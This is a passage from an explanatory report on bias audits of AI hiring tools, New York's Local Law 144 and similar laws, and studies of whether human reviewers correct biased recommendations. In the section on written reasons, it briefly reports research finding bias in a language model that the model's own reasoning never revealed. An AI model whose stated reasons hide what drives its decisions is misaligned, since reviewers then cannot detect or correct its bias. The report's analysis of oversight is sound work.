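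The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to investigate beyond the complaints it received. Its lack of evidence carries little weight, because it had barely looked for non-compliance among employers that published nothing.

### Why the law is easy to avoid

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which depends on how they use the tool. If two employers buy the same CV-scoring product, one might give the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and two other criteria 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other might give the score 30% and the other criteria 35% each, so it may not need one. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role. The score might still determine whose application a manager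 reads, but an outsider can't see that. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* criticised the city's draft rules for defining covered tools too narrowly.

Publishing an audit can also be riskier than not publishing one. The maximum fine for a single violation that lasts a year is $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer with a low impact ratio therefore has a reason not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors interviewed for a related study described clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. Published audits probably make the tools on the market look fairer than they are.

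Employers and vendors also pay their own auditors, so an auditor that often reports bad results may lose customers. Companies pay for their own financial audits too, and BABL AI states that its fee doesn't depend on its verdict. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that awarded passes even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients that failed may have kept their audits private.

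The law changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software, since Kline and colleagues found that employers also discriminated by race in their ordinary hiring.

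### What the city has done since

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, technical help from another city agency, checks on whether employers repeat their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had found. These refusals limit the value of the promises, because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them and so have little reason to complain.

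The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025.

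### What auditors need

The city considers auditors independent if they have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but a client can still shop around for a favourable auditor. Gerchick and colleagues suggest licensing or accrediting auditors and preventing such shopping. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors from an accredited list and paying them from a common fund. The risk also exists outside software. Wright and colleagues cite research on air quality that found false data from both outside auditors and the firms they were checking.

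Auditors also need access to the tool as the employer uses it. An employer may hire the auditor, but the vendor usually holds the model and much of the data. Auditors have told researchers they struggled to get what they needed. For an outcome audit, they need each applicant's score, result, job and employer, along with the cut-off that applied. To run a test with matched applications, they need to submit their own files to the deployed product. An auditor who can only review a vendor's calculations can catch errors in them but can't easily investigate questions the vendor didn't ask.

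BABL AI notes in its letter that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. Under the present rules, two competent auditors could treat missing data differently or choose different comparison groups. A useful standard would specify how to make those choices and require auditors to report results for each job with enough applicants, at the cut-offs employers actually use. Gerchick and colleagues also propose that auditors report selection rates for people whose race or sex is unknown, which would help show how much the missing data affect the results.

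A yearly audit is too infrequent for a product that runs on a language model, because changing the model in March may make January's audit obsolete. Even compliance with the yearly requirement has been hard to verify. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, and often could not tell whether the tool had changed between audits. Audits should therefore identify the version tested. When the model, prompt or cut-off changes, the auditor can repeat a matched-application test before launch and check real outcomes once enough people have applied.

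### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Vendors have legitimate reasons to limit an auditor's access, since a competitor could learn from a model's design or prompts. Gerchick and colleagues point to a compromise in which the vendor provides an interface that lets auditors run any test they like without seeing the model's internal parameters. Results are harder to protect than code because they may become evidence in court, though Workday persuaded a judge to let it withhold its bias-testing data as privileged.

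Lawmakers could reduce this fear by protecting companies from liability for publishing an audit, but overly broad protection would deprive rejected applicants of evidence they need. Filing the full results with a regulator and publishing a shorter version would only partly solve the problem, because employers would still worry about what the regulator might do with the results.

Bias audits can threaten privacy because they have to link people's race and sex to their results. If a small employer's published table includes a group of only two people, their colleagues could work out how they scored. The auditor can examine those records in confidence and publish results only for groups above a minimum size.

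The cost of an audit burdens small employers more, which is a good reason to let a vendor commission one audit for many clients. It doesn't justify publishing only pooled figures, because calculating the ratios separately for each job adds little work once an auditor has cleaned the vendor's records.

### Colorado, the European Union and California

Colorado passed a broader Act in 2024. It would have required companies that used AI for important decisions, including hiring and lending, to assess the tools' impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the Act in court, arguing that requiring AI systems to avoid "differential treatment or impact" was compelled speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that a federal judge suspended enforcement on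 27 April, after both sides asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law. In May the legislature replaced the Act with a law that doesn't require impact assessments. The original requirements never took effect, so there is no evidence on whether they would have worked better than New York's.

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on vendors. It classifies recruitment tools, tools that assess people's creditworthiness and some criminal justice tools as high-risk. Their vendors must check training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. They may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, under strict conditions, which could help fill the data gaps that weaken New York's audits. A tool that profiles applicants remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, so employers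 could not use the exemption that many in New York rely on.

But the EU has postponed these duties for such uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Vendors of hiring and credit tools will generally assess their own compliance, and they won't have to publish impact ratios. A job applicant in Paris may therefore have stronger legal protection than one in New York but less information about the tool.

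California doesn't require bias audits of hiring tools. Under employment rules in force since October 2025, employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and evidence of anti-bias testing can help them defend a discrimination claim. The quality and date of the testing matter, as does the employer's response to the results. State regulators have been paying closer attention to AI hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Illinois requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

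California's approach rewards careful testing, whereas an employer in New York can satisfy the audit requirement with random scores. California's approach also gives employers a reason to fix the gaps they find, because ignoring a known gap would look bad in court. However, an employer that expects a bad result may not test at all, and unless someone sues, nobody outside the company is likely to find out.

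## Does human review correct biased recommendations?

Many laws on automated decisions treat human judgment as a safeguard. New York exempts employers from its audit requirement when managers play the predominant role in a decision, and laws elsewhere let rejected applicants ask for a person to reconsider. Lawmakers assume that someone with the power to overrule a tool will notice when it is wrong, but the evidence only partly supports this. People often follow biased advice, and when they overrule a tool, they may do so more readily for one group than another.

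### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If they rely on contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

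The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her what her score was but kept the weights secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring, and the bank could not have explained it either, because banks generally don't have that information.

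The Court's conclusion depends on the factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Whether Article 22 applies could therefore depend on how often people depart from a score, and the same reasoning might cover a vendor whose low scorers almost never get interviews. But the Court set no threshold, and an overall departure rate can mislead. If a bank refuses 98 of 100 low scorers and 40 of 100 high scorers, its staff depart from the score in 21% of cases, yet a low score is still practically decisive.

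Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a tool's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The 2026 postponement of the Act's duties for hiring and credit tools covers these requirements too.

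Under Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act, someone whom a company rejects for a job or loan may ask for human review if a tool materially influenced the decision. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply default to the tool's output. Vendors must supply instructions for the review, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) explains. But companies must offer review only to the extent "commercially reasonable", which might excuse an employer with thousands of rejected applicants. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on meaningful review by 1 January 2027, the day the law starts to apply.

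The effect of the Colorado right also depends on who uses it. If 20% of wrongly rejected white applicants ask for a review but only 10% of wrongly rejected Black applicants do, even perfect reviewers would correct mistakes for white applicants twice as often as for Black applicants.

Under California's SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on an automated tool to discipline or dismiss someone must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the tool's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law doesn't cover hiring. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. He had vetoed a similar bill in 2025, partly because it required employers to notify workers before deploying a system. The 2026 bill dropped that requirement,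 according to Fisher Phillips (2026).

Legislators weakened the bill's review requirement before passing it. The bill texts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions required an "independent investigation", whereas the final one lets the reviewer rely on the same data the tool used. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for slow packing because a faulty scanner missed half of her parcels. A reviewer who checks only the scanner data will agree with the software. The reviewer would find the mistake only by looking at something else, such as her supervisor's evaluation.

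| Law | When a person must be involved | What that person must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | When someone asks, after an automated decision under the contract or consent exception | Intervene and let the person contest the decision | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk tool is in use | Understand the output and be able to reverse it | December 2027 for hiring and credit |
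| Colorado SB 26-189 | When someone asks, after an adverse decision | Consider relevant evidence, with authority to change the result | January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Before a dismissal or disciplinary decision based mainly on a tool | Corroborate the decision | July 2027 |

None of the four requires a company to measure how often its reviewers catch a mistake. Ben Green made a similar criticism of government policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After reviewing 41 of them, Green concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it may lend legitimacy to faulty tools. Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require evidence that its proposed oversight works.

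### Why a few corrections may not reduce bias

Even useful reviewers can leave a disparity untouched. Suppose two groups each have 400 qualified applicants, and a tool wrongly rejects 100 of them in group A and 50 in group B. The result depends on how many of these mistakes reviewers reverse in each group:

| Mistakes reversed | Still wrongly rejected in A | Still wrongly rejected in B | A divided by B |
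|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 10% in both groups | 90 | 45 | 2.0 |
| 10% in A, 20% in B | 90 | 40 | 2.25 |
| 55% in A, 10% in B | 45 | 45 | 1.0 |

If reviewers reverse 10% of the wrongful rejections in each group, 15 people get the result they deserved, but a qualified applicant in group A is still twice as likely to be rejected as one in the other group. The impact ratio among qualified applicants rises only from 0.86 to 0.87.

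To close the gap, reviewers would have to find more than half of the mistakes in group A but only a tenth of those in group B. An employer can't achieve this by telling reviewers to be more generous to group A, since that would be disparate treatment. An employer that knows what causes the mistakes, such as a penalty for career breaks, would do better to fix the tool.

### Choosing candidates with biased advice

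The example assumes that reviewers judge each case for themselves. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people do so when a tool favours one race. Its analysis covers 528 people in the United States, recruited online, and 1,526 hiring scenarios.

In each scenario, participants read a job description and five men's résumés. Two of the men were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth clearly lacked the right experience. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who rejected the unqualified man had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other. They did this first without recommendations, then with unbiased, moderately biased or severely biased ones. The moderate bias copied preferences that the researchers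 had measured in real embedding models.

For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, participants followed the recommendations closely:

| Simulated advice | Recommendations that favoured white candidates | Participants' chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 100% | 90% |
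| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favours the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference of their own in these jobs, but they reproduced the tool's moderate bias almost exactly. When the tool was severely biased towards white candidates, participants' choices shifted by 41 points. Copying the tool would have shifted them by 51, so participants corrected only about a fifth of the bias.

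People didn't reliably resist advice they thought was poor. Participants who rated it as poor were still about 45 points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the tool severely favoured the other group. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference, although these findings come from an exploratory analysis. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious racial associations tended to make fewer stereotypical choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for relying on bias training.

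The experiment probably overstates how far a recruiter would follow bad advice when one candidate is clearly better. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie, and they had no employer to answer to. But a small bias matters most among closely matched candidates, and real reviewers may have even less time than the participants did. The results also come from the more attentive participants, since the researchers dropped the 345 of 2,300 trials in which someone chose the unqualified man.

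### Judges who can ignore the score

Judges have more experience and authority than online participants, and they overrule tools far more often. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for some offences. If a nonviolent offender scored low, the guidelines recommended a sentence without jail or prison, but the judge could ignore this. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups should have been nearly alike apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

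Young offenders benefited when judges departed from the tool's recommendations. They tend to have high scores because age is a strong predictor of reoffending, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. To isolate the scores' effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with others who weren't, before and after the scores were introduced. The scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

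Whether the judges were correcting a bias depends on the purpose of the sentence. Judges have a reason to depart from an accurate prediction if they think young people are less to blame, but not if they only want to prevent crime.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

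The reform didn't detectably reduce reoffending or the overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar racial gap in Kentucky's bail decisions. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976 and later added recommendations to the scores. Because the recommendations came later, Albright could separate their effect from that of the scores, the Minneapolis Fed explains. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. They also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges differed in how closely they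 followed the recommendations.

An audit of the tool alone would miss such a gap. Suppose a tool recommends lenient bail for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants with the same low score. If judges overrule it for 300 of the Black defendants and 200 of the white ones, 70% of Black defendants and 80% of white defendants get lenient bail, even though the tool made the same recommendation for all of them.

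Overruling a tool doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most did no better than chance. If accuracy is measured by defendants' later misconduct, a judge who overrules the tool for a reason unrelated to that risk will look inaccurate. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that judges mostly overrule the tool when they have information it lacks.

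A score may also have little effect on judges. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave judges a pretrial risk score in some cases but not others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed early data from the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) and found that the score had little overall effect on decisions, defendants' later behaviour or racial differences. There were signs that it led to harsher decisions for men with high scores and milder ones for women, which an overall average would hide.

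### Recruiters who improved on the tool

The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters worked on between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a recommender system listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list, add candidates from their own searches or skip the list. They couldn't see candidates' names, photos or sex.

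Kaya and Bogers compared women's and men's selection rates:

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The tool alone, using its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |

The recruiters who looked at the list chose women from it at 0.79 times the rate for men. In their later searches, they chose women at 0.88 times the rate for men. Much of the improvement therefore came from candidates the recruiters found themselves.

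The study can't show that using the tool made recruiters fairer than working without it. Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly according to the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy, so the two sets of jobs differed. The ratios also pool different occupations, which can distort them. Comparing the tool and the recruiters on the same vacancies is safer. Where recruiters looked at the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79, so recruiters removed just over a quarter of the shortfall from 1. Kaya works for Jobindex, but the results are unfavourable to the company's software.

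These recruiters had advantages over the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. They chose candidates for a living, viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and could look beyond the tool's suggestions. The ratio also rose at each stage, from 0.73 among the candidates they viewed to 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer attention, which is plausible, though they didn't vary the time recruiters spent.

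People can still make biased choices from a fair list. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but bias persisted in those where people had strong preferences.

### Written reasons from language models

A language model can give a reason for each recommendation, which may help a reviewer catch errors. If the model rejects a nurse for lacking a licence and the licence is on the CV, the reviewer can spot the mistake in seconds. But a fluent reason may also make a biased recommendation more convincing, and it won't always contain a clue to the bias. Karvonen and Marks detected bias in Claude 4 Sonnet that its reasoning never revealed.

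Research on explanations for other kinds of AI advice is mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation or the difficulty of the task. It is still unclear whether written reasons help recruiters catch bias. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, recommends comparing people working alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to evidence in the application. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the tool more for some groups than for others.

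An auditor could test whether explanations affect reviewers' decisions by showing them the same wrong rejections with and without explanations. If reviewers reverse 30% of the unexplained rejections but only 15% of the explained ones, the employer should hide the explanations until reviewers have decided.

### How to audit reviewers and the tool together

To measure how a tool changes decisions, an auditor can withhold its score from reviewers in a random sample of cases. Suppose reviewers advance 40% of women and 41% of men without the score, and 34% of women and 41% of men with it. The score has widened the gap from one percentage point to seven. This comparison reflects everything the reviewers do, including any bias of their own, but it needs a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the gap at these rates, an employer would need about 3,000 applicants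 in each of the four groups (women and men, with and without the score).

Smaller employers can learn more from each case by recording the reviewer's judgment before showing the tool's score. Suppose reviewers initially want to advance 100 women and 100 men whom the tool would reject. If they change their minds about 60 of the women but only 30 of the men after seeing the scores, the tool's advice harms women more. Judging first may also help reviewers resist bad advice, so an employer could keep the practice after the audit. If the employer drops the practice, the audit may understate how much reviewers normally defer to the tool.

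Neither method shows whether the final decision was right. The auditor can test this by inserting known errors, such as a fictitious application that clearly meets the criteria but carries a recommendation to reject. Suppose the auditor inserts 100 of these for each of two groups, and reviewers catch 20 in one group and 35 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The auditor should also include correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. The fictitious applications should not take interview places from real applicants.

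The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is easy to log but hard to interpret by itself. Suppose 50 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and two reviewers each change 50, an override rate of 5%. The first changes exactly the wrong ones and leaves no errors. The second picks 50 at random, which would typically fix two or three errors and create 47 or 48 new ones, leaving about 95 in total.

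Equal override rates across groups aren't necessarily fair. If a tool wrongly rejects twice as many people in one group as in another, good reviewers should reverse more of that group's rejections. The auditor should compare override rates with how often reviewers caught the planted errors. The auditor should also count reversed rejections separately from reversed approvals, since they have opposite effects on applicants.

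Auditors can use the time spent on each case to detect cursory reviews. If reviewers typically spend 90 seconds on recommended applicants and five seconds on rejected ones, they probably aren't reading the rejected applications. The ICO treats rejections approved this way as solely automated. A longer time is weaker evidence of care, because a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it. The auditor should also compare these times by group, because reviewers may give one group's rejections less attention.

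### What reviewers need

Reviewers can't correct a tool's mistakes unless they can see the application and know the job criteria and the kinds of mistakes the tool tends to make. SCHUFA's clients generally didn't know how the agency calculated its scores, so a loan officer who doubted a score would have struggled to find the fault. Colorado's requirement that vendors supply review instructions might help, since a vendor could tell reviewers, for instance, that its tool often misreads foreign qualifications.

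The most obvious drawback of human review is the time it takes. At four minutes each, 1,000 rejected applications would take one person about 67 hours. An employer that can't spare the time could review every application near the cut-off and a random sample of the rest. A hundred randomly chosen rejections would take less than seven hours. If 10 of them were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 5% and 18%, which is high enough to justify fixing the tool.

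Reviewers need the authority to overrule a tool in practice as well as in written policy. A recruiter who needs a director's approval to reverse a rejection will seldom ask for it. Some systems also make it easier to agree with the tool, which takes one click, than to disagree, which requires a written justification. An employer could ask for a short reason in both cases, at least for a random sample of decisions.

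Reviewers also need to know that disagreeing won't count against them. Albright's results suggest that judges followed lenient recommendations partly because the advice shielded them from blame if a defendant committed a violent crime. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. Recruiters may face similar incentives. A manager may blame them for accepting a candidate the tool rejected who then fails in the job, but nobody finds out if they reject a good one. Employers could counter this by judging reviewers on planted cases with known answers instead of on how often they agree with the tool.
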